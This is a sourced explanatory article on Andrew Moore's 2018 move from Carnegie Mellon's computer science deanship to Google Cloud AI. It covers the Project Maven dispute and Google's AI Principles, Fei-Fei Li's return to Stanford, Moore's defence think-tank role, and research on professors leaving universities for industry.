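# Andrew W. Moore's 2018 move from Carnegie Mellon to Google Cloud AI

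## Moore, Google Cloud and the Project Maven dispute before the move

Andrew W. Moore is a computer scientist who has twice left Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for Google. He first left in 2006 to open the company's engineering office in the city. In 2018 he gave up the deanship of the university's School of Computer Science to run Google Cloud AI, the part of Google's cloud business that sells AI tools and services to other organisations. Google announced the move on 10 September 2018. Three months earlier, staff protests had pushed the company to give up a Pentagon contract and publish rules for its AI. The contract belonged to the division Moore was about to join, and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor he was replacing, had become a public face of the dispute.

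### Moore's career to 2018

Moore earned his doctorate at Cambridge in 1991 and joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty two years later as an assistant professor of computer science and robotics. His early work used robotics and data mining to solve manufacturing problems. Later his research group, the Auton Lab, developed methods for quickly finding statistical patterns in very large datasets. Applications included searching for distant asteroids and detecting a bioterrorist attack early from changes in pharmacy purchases. When Google chose him in December 2005 to head its planned Pittsburgh office, he was 40 and his lab had 30 students, programmers and faculty, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Professor Chosen To Head Google Engineering Office in Pittsburgh*.

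Moore stayed at Google for eight years, during which the office grew to hundreds of employees. He led engineering work on AdWords (Google's advertising system), Shopping and Search. His last post there was vice president of engineering for Google Commerce, CIO Dive reported. In August 2014 he returned to Carnegie Mellon as dean, succeeding Randal Bryant. The university already had ties to Google. More than 500 of its alumni worked there, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Google VP Named Dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science*, and Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, was a former trustee.

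### What Google Cloud AI sold

Google Cloud rents out computing power and software over the internet. Diane Greene, then its chief executive, described the AI group's work in *Google Cloud AI* (Greene, 2018). Customers could buy ready-made services for vision, language, speech and conversation, or run their own models at scale on Google's specialised chips. A newer product, Cloud AutoML, let developers who knew little about machine learning build models for their own business problems. The group also brought together more than 2 million data scientists through Kaggle, an online community.

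Greene measured success in commercial terms. She counted over 15,000 paying customers on the platform, and ten thousand more who had started using the AutoML products since their release in July 2018. She wanted Moore to go on building the technology "and bringing it to customers". Her measures did not include research papers, and Google's research laboratories were a separate operation. Google Cloud also faced commercial pressure. Amazon and Microsoft both had bigger cloud businesses, and CIO Dive saw AI as a way for Google to set itself apart. The cloud division had also had a run of departures. Pulse Ghana's *As expected, Google Cloud's head of AI will step aside* noted that one senior recruit from Intel had resigned after barely seven months.

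The job at Google Cloud was to get other companies to use Google's AI, and the US military was one possible customer. Google still gave the job to eminent academics, first Li and then Moore. Presumably their scientific reputations helped with recruiting and sales.

### The Maven contract and what the software did

Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme that uses AI to analyse military data such as drone video. Google quietly took on part of the work in September 2017. The contract, which ran through an intermediary, ECS Federal, barred press releases without both sides' consent. These details come from internal emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

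Greene told staff that the deal was worth "only" $9 million. In the emails, however, Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, had put the total at $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She added that spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the programme grew. The Intercept read that last figure as Google's expected revenue, but it could equally be the budget of the whole programme. It is therefore weaker evidence of what Google hoped to earn than the $15 million is of what Google had agreed. Black also linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, which The Intercept took to mean JEDI, a ten-year contract worth $10 billion.

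The most specific account of the software is an internal Google timeline that The Intercept also obtained. The initial work was on "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects" in drone footage. The users were Air Force data analysts. A Google Cloud team went to Beale Air Force Base to meet them in October 2017, and the analysts were due to begin testing the product in June 2018.

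Press reports often went further than this. The Associated Press (2018) wrote that Google's algorithms served to "improve the targeting of drone strikes", and SiliconANGLE (2018) described the contract in nearly the same terms. The documents don't support the stronger claim that Google's software targeted strikes. In her June 2018 post on the Google blog, Greene described the contract as "drone video footage and low-res object identification". The internal timeline, which Google did not write for the public, supports her main point that the software labelled what was in the video for people to look at.

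The protesters still had some reason to worry, because an analyst who finds vehicles or buildings faster can pass them on faster to whoever plans a strike. According to the same timeline, Google's engineers were also considering how to meet the customer's wish for "more challenging use-cases". *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) used the most careful wording, early in the dispute, when it said the technology "could be used" to improve targeting. Greene's assurance to staff that the work was "not for lethal purposes" described Google's intention but could not guarantee what the Air Force would do with the results. She conceded in June that Google "can not control all downstream uses of our technology".

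### The petition and the decision of 1 June

The Intercept and the technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in Maven in March 2018. By 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a protest letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology".

Management made concessions in stages. At a staff meeting in the second week of April, Greene said that the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work of this kind until it had them. She also said she was sorry that Google had signed the Maven contract without such principles, according to accounts in the trade publication Defense One that Fortune relayed. The protests continued. The signatures passed 4,000, more than 200 academics and researchers called on Google to withdraw, and "Do the Right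 Thing" stickers appeared in the New York office. A departing engineer asked Google to name a conference room after Clara Immerwahr, the German chemist who took her own life in 1915 after speaking out against the use of science in war.

About a dozen employees resigned, according to The Intercept and to Business Insider, which credited the figure to Gizmodo. Kelleher (2018) wrote of "dozens" in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, but the lower figure has more support.

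On Friday 1 June, Greene told employees at a weekly meeting that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. The first reports relied on people who had heard her, including the unnamed source in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018), a New York Times article reprinted in The Bend Bulletin. Greene confirmed the decision publicly on 7 June, writing that Google would not pursue follow-on contracts for Maven but "honors its contracts" and would complete the existing one.

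Greene's own post predates August 2018 by almost two months, so the coverage that puts the decision in August is wrong. Reports also differ on when the contract was to end. The Associated Press gave the end of 2019, but in the same sentence called it an 18-month deal. Eighteen months from September 2017 is March 2019, the date The Intercept later reported.

The staff had gained a lot, but Google did not cancel the contract as they had asked. When it ended, another company took over the work and used Google's ordinary cloud computing service for part of it. The episode has still become the standard example of tech workers changing their employer's mind. Nolan (2026) drew the comparison in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* when Google signed a new Pentagon deal.

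### The AI Principles as published in 2018

Google published the promised principles on 7 June 2018, the day of Greene's post. The text has two parts. The first gives seven objectives: AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the other six. The second part, which mattered more to the protesters, names four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

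- technologies that cause, or are likely to cause, overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- tools that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of "internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose runs against "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

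Each of these leaves room for judgement. The ban on harmful technologies let Google go ahead despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The principles allowed surveillance as such. The weapons clause depends on a technology's principal purpose, which is awkward for principles that came out of the Maven dispute. The principal purpose of a program that labels objects in drone video is labelling, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on what happens several steps later. On a plain reading, the principles did not clearly forbid Maven. Google left Maven by a separate decision, six days before it published the principles. Kelleher's headline called them a "vague pledge", which seems fair for the exclusions but a little harsh on the document as a whole, since the seventh objective commits Google to considering how close a product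 is to a harmful use, how unique it is, how large its impact would be, and whether Google is supplying a general tool or building something to order.

In the same text, Google also promised to keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and said it would "actively look for" more such work. Greene gave a slightly different list in her post, which she wrote to reassure cloud customers: cybersecurity, productivity tools, healthcare and "other forms of cloud initiatives", a phrase that could cover a great deal. She said Google Cloud would not support the use of AI "for weaponized systems". This policy was in force when Moore agreed to take the job, but Google has since changed it.

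### Fei-Fei Li's emails and return to Stanford

Li was one of the best-known people in AI when she took leave from Stanford at the start of 2017 to become chief scientist at Google Cloud. She had built ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition systems, and she often wrote and spoke about "human-centered" AI.

In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li joined an email exchange about how to publicise the Maven contract. "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI," she wrote to Scott Frohman, who ran defence and intelligence sales. She warned that weaponised AI was perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field and that the press would treat it as "red meat". In another message she worried about stories that Google was "secretly building AI weapons", and urged colleagues to protect the "very positive images" that she and Diane Greene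 had been building for the cloud business. The emails reached the New York Times and The Intercept in May 2018.

Critics inside and outside Google took Li's messages as proof that she cared more about the company's image than about the ethics of the work. The messages are about publicity and show her advising on an announcement, but they don't show that she sought or negotiated the deal. Business Insider reported in *Google's rock star chief scientist for AI is under fire* (2018) that it was unclear whether she had any part in winning it. Li told the New York Times that it was "deeply against my principles" to work on any project she thought would weaponise AI. She told Hempel (2018), in *Fei-Fei Li's Quest to Make AI Better for Humanity*, that before the outcry she had thought the technology "fairly innocuous" and had not foreseen a revolt. She said she had then helped write the AI Principles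 and delayed her preparations for leaving so that she could see them through.

When Li's departure became public in September 2018, Greene wrote that Li was returning to Stanford "as originally planned", but several outlets linked the departure to the Project Maven dispute. BusinessLIVE's *Fei-Fei Li, Google’s AI maven, returns to academia* (2018) opened by saying she was leaving "after controversy" over the Pentagon deal.

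A January 2017 news item on the website of Li's laboratory at Stanford University says that she would be on leave "till the second half of 2018". Google signed the Maven contract eight months later, so nobody can have written the item as cover for the Maven dispute. Her 2023 memoir closely matches it. In the chapter that Macmillan excerpted as *Pins and Needles in D.C*, Li describes a twenty-one-month sabbatical, which would have ended in September 2018 if it began in January 2017. She also recalls being "only months away" from a full-time return when she testified to Congress in June 2018.

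The other evidence for a planned return adds less than it seems to. Business Insider reported on 27 June 2018 that Li was due back at Stanford within six months and might keep an advisory title at Google, and both things happened. But the reporter took the date from "material posted online", very likely the laboratory's note, which *Fei-Fei Li to resign from Google Cloud* (Liu, 2018) also cited in September. The note and the two articles therefore count as one source. A Google spokesman also said in September that she had always planned to return, repeating Greene's claim.

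The evidence on the other side is mostly timing and hearsay. A source quoted in Yicai Global's *Why Is Li Feifei Leaving Google's AI Lab?* said that Li had not "achieved much" by Google's internal performance measures. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why her return date was fixed in 2017. A better objection comes from Business Insider's June article, whose reporter thought Li had looked like someone Google might try to keep until the emails leaked. Leave can be extended, and professors do resign their chairs. Li told Hempel that she did not want to forfeit her position at Stanford.

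Li's return to Stanford was planned, so Maven did not create the vacancy that Moore filled. Nobody has said on record whether Google would have pressed her to stay in a calmer year, or whether she would have agreed.

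## The announcement, Moore's reasons and the press coverage

Moore emailed colleagues and students on Tuesday 28 August 2018 to say he was leaving Carnegie Mellon, thirteen days before Google named him as Li's successor. Aupperlee (2018) reported in *Andrew Moore to step down as dean* that Moore had accepted a position outside the university, promised to announce it soon, and said only that it was not at another university. The official statement that day referred to "a new professional opportunity" without naming the employer.

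Carnegie Mellon University's *Moore Steps Down as Dean of CMU’s School of Computer Science* reported that Moore was giving up both the deanship and his professorship of computer science and robotics at the end of the calendar year, so unlike Li, he had no chair to return to. In Google's announcement, Greene later mentioned only the deanship. Under Moore, the school's first-year class had grown from 139 students in 2014 to 211, and women had reached parity with men in the last three intakes. That autumn, the school began offering the first undergraduate degree in AI in the United States.

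Greene named Moore's new employer on Monday 10 September, writing that he would join Google Cloud full-time at the end of 2018, "advising in the meantime". So he would also be advising Google for the rest of his deanship, though Greene did not say how much of his time this would take.

On 2 October the university appointed Tom Mitchell as interim dean. Spice (2018) recounted in *Mitchell Named CMU's Interim Dean of School of Computer Science* that Mitchell had co-founded the centre that became the world's first machine learning department. The search for a permanent dean took until the following summer. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2019) reported that Martial Hebert, the head of the university's Robotics Institute, took over on 15 August 2019.

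Moore stayed in Pittsburgh and worked from Google's office there, though he expected to travel to other Google sites. WESA, a local radio station, asked Google whether more of the AI group would move to the city, and the company said it had "nothing else to share".

### When Moore started at Google

Published dates for Moore's start range from September 2018 to January 2019. Quartz's April 2019 article *Google's AI is growing up* originally said he rejoined in December 2018, but the editors corrected this to September. Fortune (2019) said he became head of AI in late 2018, while Fortune (2021) said he rejoined in January 2019. Spice's notice said he would step down as dean in November.

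Most of these dates fit together if Moore moved in stages. He was due to start advising in September, which probably explains the correction in Quartz. By early November he was speaking in public as head of the group. A blogger quoted an interview with "Google's Cloud AI boss" on 9 November, and on 14 November, according to Synced's *2018 in Review* (2018), Moore spoke at a Google Cloud event as vice president and Cloud AI head. CCS Insight's *Google Cloud Ups Its Enterprise AI Game* described Greene presenting him to customers in San Francisco as the new vice president of AI.

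The best date for Moore's formal start at Google is January 2019. Google Cloud's biography of him, *Andrew W. Moore*, gives that date, and it fits Greene's plan for him to start full-time after leaving the university at the end of the year. His position at Carnegie Mellon in November, when he was already appearing for Google, is less clear. He may have handed over the deanship that month and kept his professorship until December, which would reconcile the university's two statements.

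### What Moore said about the move

Moore publicly explained why he liked the new job but said little about why he was leaving Carnegie Mellon. In August, when he could not yet talk about Google, he used the email and the university's statement to praise the School of Computer Science (SCS). He wrote that he would "always be part of CMU in heart" and would look for ways to help. He also said that "the world has never needed a strong SCS more than it does today". That was at least as good a reason to stay as to leave, and he did not say what had outweighed it.

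Moore gave his first reason in Greene's post of 10 September, where he described the job as a chance to help Google "bring useful AI to all the other industry verticals", meaning sectors outside technology. He said he was "bursting with excitement" about it. He had used the same words about the future of the school two weeks earlier, so we can't infer much from them about how he compared the two jobs.

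Moore told WESA a little more. Boden quoted him in *CMU Computer Science Dean Headed To Google, But Staying In Pittsburgh* on Google's "real push to democratize AI tools" and offer them to "folks who are not themselves technology companies", which he thought was "a really positive direction for the world". Greene also used "democratize" to describe the group's work, so Moore's stated reason was more or less the company's own marketing.

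He may well have believed it. Much of his research had been on practical problems, and his remarks that November suggest he thought putting AI to use was the hard part. In MIT Technology Review's *AI is not “magic dust” for your company, says Google’s Cloud AI boss* (2018), he compared the change to electrification, which he said took two or three decades to alter how the world worked. He said some senior people had been led to think they could sprinkle AI on an organisation and make it smarter, but that doing it successfully "is a slog". His method was to break a customer's problem into perception, decision-making and action, match each to a part of the business, and assemble the result from Google's ready-made components.

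The CNET article *'AI is very, very stupid,' says Google's AI leader* (2018) reports that at the customer event on 14 November, Moore called current AI "very, very stupid" because it could not reason by analogy or think creatively. He added that existing tools could still do a great deal for safety and productivity. Moore made these remarks to promote Google's products, after he had taken the job, and did not offer them as his reasons for leaving, although someone with those views had good reason to prefer a company with thousands of business customers to a university.

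Moore did not discuss pay or why he chose that moment. No comment by him from 2018 on Project Maven or the AI Principles has turned up either. Greene mentioned the principles in her post, but the statement she quoted from Moore does not mention them. It is therefore unknown whether Google's decision to leave Maven affected how attractive he found the job.

Farnam Jahanian, the university's president, publicly supported the move. In August he had said that Moore's impact on the university and the city "cannot be overstated". In Greene's post he said that Moore was living up to a Carnegie Mellon ideal by applying ideas developed at the university to "real-world environments", and that the move would strengthen the university's "long-standing partnership with Google". That partnership gave Jahanian a reason to be gracious, and he could hardly have used Google's own announcement to complain about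 losing a dean. His words are good evidence that the university wanted to stay close to Google, but weaker evidence that it was content to see Moore go.

### The first reports

According to Business Insider, GeekWire was the first outlet to report Greene's post. On 10 and 11 September, most outlets treated the news as a succession story in which Li was the better-known figure. Synced (2018) connected the post to Moore's unexplained email from the previous month. VentureBeat listed the products Google Cloud had launched under Li and briefly mentioned Maven, the Pentagon contract. *Google AI executive at the center of Project Maven is quitting* (Stangel, 2018) quoted at length from Li's leaked email about publicity. Its headline suggests that she resigned over Maven, although she had long planned her return to Stanford.

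The Next Web's *AI guru Fei Fei Li set to leave Google this year* (2018) was more careful on this point, noting that nothing tied Li's departure to the controversy. But it also made the worst mistake in the early coverage, saying that Moore was returning to his "former job as head of Google Cloud's AI division". He had never held that job, and his last post at Google had been in its commerce division. The error makes a new appointment look like a routine return and hides that Google had picked someone from outside the cloud business.

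The same article credited the news that Moore was leaving to a student newspaper's report from the previous day, but his email was almost two weeks old by then. The Indian wire service IANS repeated this in a story that Business Standard ran as *Andrew Moore to take over Fei Fei Li*. VentureBeat and GeekWire made smaller errors. VentureBeat said Moore had been at Carnegie Mellon since 2000, but he had been there since 1993. GeekWire wrongly dated the Maven decision to August, the month Moore resigned, which could suggest that the two were linked.

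None of these reports mentioned Moore's own work on national security. Greene had left it out of her post, which reporters relied on heavily on the first day.

### The CNAS task force

Within days of the announcement, Business Insider reported that Moore co-chaired a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with strong ties to the US military. His co-chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, and the article quoted a description of Work as "the driving force behind the creation of Project Maven". On 13 September, The Next Web's *Google Cloud's new AI head comes with his own ties* (2018) made the same connection.

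By then, Moore's role had been public for six months. CNAS (2018) had announced the task force on 15 March, with Moore and Work as chairs and fourteen other members. Nobody on the list came from Google. The members included executives from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and the network company Cisco, the former senior Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy, and several academics. They also included Shivon Zilis, who worked with OpenAI, and Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, a body concerned with responsible uses of the technology.

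The leaders of the task force explained its purpose to reporters the same day, in a briefing that Moore missed. According to the transcript (CNAS, 2018), Paul Scharre, the executive director, wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI research and help the federal government buy and use the technology. He also wanted to prepare for malicious use by others, ensure that American military uses were safe and lawful, and think through the economic effects. Work expected this to take 18 months. In a June primer (CNAS, 2018), he wrote of wanting to debate "the acceptable boundaries" of AI in security. The task force studied policy and did not build weapons or award contracts.

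At the briefing, a reporter asked how the Pentagon could get Silicon Valley companies to work on sensitive projects. Work, one of the two chairs of Moore's task force, replied that he favoured a national AI agency. It could settle questions such as who owned the intellectual property, he said, and combine the strengths of government laboratories and technology companies, including, "hopefully", in defence. He added that the Chinese government directed its companies and armed forces to work together, and he wanted the task force to consider how a democracy might do something similar by consent. So Work hoped to draw companies like Google further into defence work, and he said this in the same month that the press revealed Google's part in Maven.

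Work became blunter once Google had decided to leave. On 26 June he said that the company was creating a "moral hazard" for itself and its employees, according to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). He said Google's staff worried that the project might take lives, but asked, "what if it saves American lives?" The Washington Times (2018) reported that he put the possible number at 500. There is no record of whether Moore agreed with him. As co-chairs of a think-tank panel, they didn't have to share each other's opinions, and Moore had accepted the role before the protest at Google became public.

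The later articles overstated his position in other ways. The Next Web called him co-chair of the think tank itself, when he was co-chair of one group within it, and wrongly dated his appointment to May. Its headline referred to his "own ties" to Maven, but the only tie it reported was that he sat on a panel with Work. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, went further in an article that Eurasia Review reprinted as *Google Hires Head Of Major Defense Task Force*. It called him "head" rather than co-chair and said that the group aimed to develop uses of AI against foreign threats. RT also complained that CNAS was "relentlessly hawkish over Russia", which suggests why the appointment interested a Russian state outlet. It conceded that hiring Moore did not automatically mean Google was "back in with Pentagon".

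### The 2017 talk and the former employee's objection

Business Insider also quoted from a talk on AI and global security that Moore gave in 2017. The talk appears to be the opening keynote that CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* (2017) lists for its conference in Washington on 1 November that year. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, spoke at the same event, as did Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI.

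Moore told the audience that it was now practical to watch "pretty much the whole world" with autonomous drones. The summary at the top of Business Insider's article included only this claim. The full quotation, further down, adds "I'm not saying we'd want to do that" and his point that no gap in the technology stood in the way. He was describing what was feasible, and the remark on its own does not show that he wanted it done.

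In a second passage, Moore showed more interest in military uses, raising the "open question" of whether developers could build digital assistants for "warfighters and commanders" that would give them a fuller picture of a battle without overwhelming them with information. He also spoke of AI as a threat, saying that if a gifted graduate student could produce something quickly, "so can someone less desirable", and that the country had to be ready.

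Moore had been willing to help the armed forces for some time. The article mentioned other defence work, which is better evidence of his own involvement than his serving alongside Work. His university biography referred to "detection and surveillance of terror threats", and a September 2017 advisory report on unmanned systems for the US Navy listed him as a contributor to its fact-finding.

He was also cautious about releasing AI systems. Pulse Nigeria, which carried a fuller copy of the article, quoted him on self-driving cars. He said he would not want to launch a fleet, even if it would halve the deaths in a city, without "formal proofs of correctness", meaning mathematical proofs that the software could not cause unnecessary deaths. This very demanding standard would delay a system that saved lives on balance. He was talking about civilian vehicles and did not say whether he would require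 the same proofs for military software.

Business Insider quoted one unnamed former Google employee who was angry about the appointment. "Googlers want less alignment with the military-industrial complex, not more," this person said, and the hire was "like a punch in the face" to those who had signed the letter against Maven. A Google spokesman declined to comment. Business Insider predicted that the hire would raise questions among current staff, but neither it nor The Next Web quoted any of them.

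Both outlets contrasted these concerns with Moore's statement, made when CNAS launched the task force, that AI systems should empower people without replacing them, in a way that "keeps ultimate decision authority with the human". The Next Web wondered whether this would satisfy Google's employees. There was little reason to think so. Moore's principle rules out weapons that choose to kill on their own, but most of the protesters had objected to Maven, which met his condition because people still made the decisions, acting on what the software labelled. Work, too, said at the March briefing that the Pentagon was "intent on trying to keep humans in the loop".

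Moore's statement was also looser than Google's new policy in one respect, because the AI Principles banned weapons with or without a person in control and his statement contains no such limit. But he was speaking three months before Google published the principles, and for a different organisation, so the difference does not show that he opposed them.

### What the role shows about Google's intentions

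The appointment shows that Google was willing to hire someone with a prominent role in national security, even after the spring's protests. The company could easily have known about the task force, since CNAS had named Moore in its announcement. Greene may have deliberately left it out of her post because Maven was so recent, but the post was short and omitted most of his other activities too.

It does not show that Google hired him to return to Maven or win other military work. The Next Web's first article, written before the task force came up, had called Moore an unsurprising choice because few other candidates had his experience. He would have been a strong candidate even without defence connections. A head of Cloud AI who was comfortable with military customers also fitted the policy Google had announced in June.

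Google already had such connections at a much higher level of the company. When Schmidt spoke at the 2017 conference, he was chairing both Alphabet's board and a Defense Department advisory board on innovation. Moore's task force seat added little to these links, though the former employee was right that hiring him did nothing to weaken them.

RT had suggested that if Moore meant to keep both posts, he should say publicly how he would keep them separate. How long he kept both is unclear. By August 2021 the task force no longer listed him, and Sarah Sewall, an executive at the investment firm IQT, was co-chairing it with Work. That month CNAS (2021) announced new members, including Charina Chou, who led Google's policy work on emerging technologies.

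## Professors leaving for industry: Moore's argument, the critics and the evidence

Moore had argued publicly about professors leaving for industry well before he left himself. In January 2015, five months after Moore became dean, Uber recruited about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon, four of them professors and the rest technical staff, to start a self-driving car centre in Pittsburgh. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) put the loss at 40 of the 140 staff of the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, and noted that Uber had earlier promised to fund research there. The recruits included the robotics centre's director, and Uber attracted them with doubled salaries and bonuses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Inside Higher Ed.

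Moore thought the press had made too much of the departures to Uber. In StrictlyVC's April 2016 interview *It's Not Just Uber*, he said that four of about 40 faculty had taken leave to work there and that the public perception was "what really hurts". Losing a tenth of the faculty is a modest setback, but the robotics centre had lost more than a quarter of its staff, mostly technical people whom newly hired professors would not directly replace. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*, by contrast, overstated the losses in 2018 when it said Uber had "cleaned out" the robotics lab. By The Economist's figures, about 100 people stayed.

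### Moore's 2016 essay

Moore set out his position in August 2016 in an essay for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. He admitted that competition with industry was getting "more bruising by the year". But he rejected the word "poaching" and wrote of a "free market for brilliant people", which he thought was good for universities as well as companies.

Moore's main claim was that universities could not expect professors in fast-moving fields to stay for three or four decades, so they should plan for people who teach for five or ten years, spend a few at a company or startup, and then come back. Between five and 15 of his faculty took leave each year. He cited himself as an example of someone who had returned.

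He offered little evidence that this was typical. In April he told StrictlyVC that "most" of those who left came back, but in August he wrote only that "many do". He gave no figures either time. His own absence had lasted eight years, twice the longest leave he described in the interview.

Moore also called money "a secondary concern". He wrote that researchers cared even more about changing the world, and that a company could put their technology in front of millions of people. People who were leaving complained to him most often about bureaucracy. He still wanted more federal money for research, given as large grants with few conditions to people with proven records. Japan and Europe had kept talent this way, he said, and similar Pentagon funding had helped Carnegie Mellon and a few other institutions establish computer science as a field.

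Moore thought the public gained too. He argued that governments pay for much academic research and should expect a return, and that one of the most effective ways to get it is for inventors to take their knowledge into industry themselves.

Finally, Moore said that departures made room for new people. He said the school was hiring 27 new faculty in robotics and computer science while four professors were leaving for Uber. In April he had put the number of hires at 17, about half in robotics and half in machine learning. The two counts may cover different periods or departments. Both are far higher than the number of departures, but neither accounts for seniority. He added that colleagues had finished the work Uber's recruits left behind, and that the school's rescue robot still competed in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

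### The seed corn problem and the tragedy of the commons

Moore had sounded less confident that spring. On 2 April 2016 The Economist reported that he worried about a potential "seed corn" problem, in which universities would one day have too few staff to produce the next generation of researchers. The Economist quoted only the words "seed corn", so it is hard to tell how worried he was.

The worry is consistent with the essay, because a dean could be right that his school was coping even if the country as a whole was losing teachers. Carnegie Mellon had one of the strongest computer science schools in the country and could fill its vacancies, sometimes by hiring from other universities, which then had vacancies of their own.

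Ed Lazowska, a professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that corporate recruiting was a "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource because each of them gains by taking more. Here the resource is the supply of trained researchers. A company that hires a professor gets the full benefit of that professor's work, but some years later every company and university has fewer new experts to hire. No company has much reason to hold back if its rivals don't.

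Procaccia (2019), a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon, Moore's old university, used the same phrase in *Bloomberg Opinion* on 7 January 2019, the month Moore formally started at Google. He asked who would train the next generation of AI innovators if industry kept hiring the leading scholars.

By then Moore had become an example of the AI brain drain, as researchers call the movement of AI professors from universities to companies. Axios listed him among recent high-profile departures to industry, alongside Pedro Domingos, a University of Washington professor on leave at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. Moore had not yet said where he was going when the article appeared.

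### Dual affiliation

Facebook answered the critics with dual affiliation, in which a professor divides working time between a company and a university. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, kept his professorship at New York University but spent 80% of his time at the company. By 2018, Facebook had hired at least a dozen AI researchers on similar terms, and it told Axios that it avoided taking too many from any one faculty.

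The Berkeley professor Ben Recht and two other computer scientists attacked the model in a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". According to Axios, they argued that it harmed students and held back research and innovation. Another critic, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon, was more concerned about which questions researchers ask. A university might study how social media changes the way people think, he said, while the company that runs the network asks whether sad posts keep people using it longer.

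Jitendra Malik, a longtime Berkeley professor who had joined Facebook that year, replied that its researchers chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected badly on the company. He still advised students at Berkeley, though he spent most of his time at Facebook. He said he did not feel guilty because he had paid his "dues to academia".

Malik's reply is a reasonable answer to DeDeo, at least for researchers of his standing. It is a weaker answer to Recht, because students still get less time with a professor who is mostly elsewhere, and talk of dues implies that the university loses something when a professor leaves. Facebook's promise to spread its hiring protects individual departments but doesn't reduce the total number of professors leaving. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, suggested as a compromise that professors split their time evenly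 between university and industry. The critics Axios interviewed preferred that companies pay for more academic posts and grants.

It is unclear whether dual affiliation has since become rarer. In *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025), Anasse Bari of New York University said that it had, because companies were offering millions of dollars for full-time commitment. Other professors Sternlicht interviewed saw no change.

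### What departures cost students

In 2016 The Economist could find no reliable statistics on how many academics were joining technology companies. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin later collected some by hand, mainly from LinkedIn profiles, for *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, which the Journal of Finance published in 2024. In a July 2022 draft, they counted 211 AI professors at North American universities who took industry jobs or founded AI startups between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 70 kept a university post. One professor left in 2004, compared with 40 in each of 2017 and 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of the 211, more than Amazon or Microsoft. Carnegie Mellon lost 16, more than any other university, and all 16 had tenure.

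Gofman and Jin studied whether these departures affected students. They looked at 84 universities and identified 504 people who graduated between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI startups. For each university and year, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left, wholly or partly. They tested whether a university produced fewer AI founders after losing more professors, allowing for lasting differences between universities, trends common to all of them, and changes in a department's ranking.

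When departures of tenured professors rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized variation in the data), there were nearly 5% fewer AI founders among students graduating four to six years later. Their startups also raised about 20% less early funding, an average drop of $1.66 million. Departures in the three years before graduation had no significant effect, and neither did the loss of untenured professors. The economists think the most likely explanation is that students who arrived after a professor had left never learned from that person, while earlier students had at least some chance to.

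The main alternative explanation is that something else was going wrong at these universities or in their cities. General decline at the universities is an unlikely cause, because Gofman and Jin found no similar fall in other information technology startups by graduates of the same universities. Local economic trouble is also unlikely, since 87% of the AI founders set up their companies in a different city from their university.

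The study was not an experiment, and professors may have left for reasons that also affected their students. The economists' LinkedIn search found, on average, 71% of the AI professors at the four universities they checked. The effect on founders is small in absolute terms, because an average university in the sample produced only about two AI founders every three years. The study's biggest weakness for judging Moore's argument is that it counts professors who leave without subtracting those who return. It also doesn't weigh what students lost against what professors achieved in industry, so it can't settle his claim about the public's return on research.

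The evidence better supports his claim about new people. Gofman (2021) reported in *The AI brain drain*, a blog post about follow-up work on an earlier, smaller sample, that the harm disappeared when a university replaced a departing professor with someone of similar credentials. The harm grew worse when the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked institution. So Moore's 17 or 27 new hires would have made up for his losses only if enough of them were as experienced as the people who left. Hiring a comparable replacement from another university would also leave that university with a professor to replace.

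Gofman also found that professors who moved part-time did more damage than those who left completely. He suggested that they were distracted from teaching but still held posts that the university could otherwise fill. This supports Recht's side. However, Gofman noted that the most prominent professors were also the most likely to keep a university post, so losing part of their time could matter more than losing a less prominent professor completely.

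### Pay, publications and returns

The best evidence on Moore's other claims comes from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings to follow 42,000 AI researchers, including any who stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. These figures cover anyone who publishes mainly on AI, including many junior researchers, so they don't mean that two thirds of AI professors had left for industry.

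About 70% of those who moved to industry were still there five years later, which is in tension with Moore's view that most people come back. But Moore was talking about established faculty on leave from a leading school, who had jobs to return to, and many of the people in the Census data did not. Carnegie Mellon could have settled the matter by publishing its own figures on leave.

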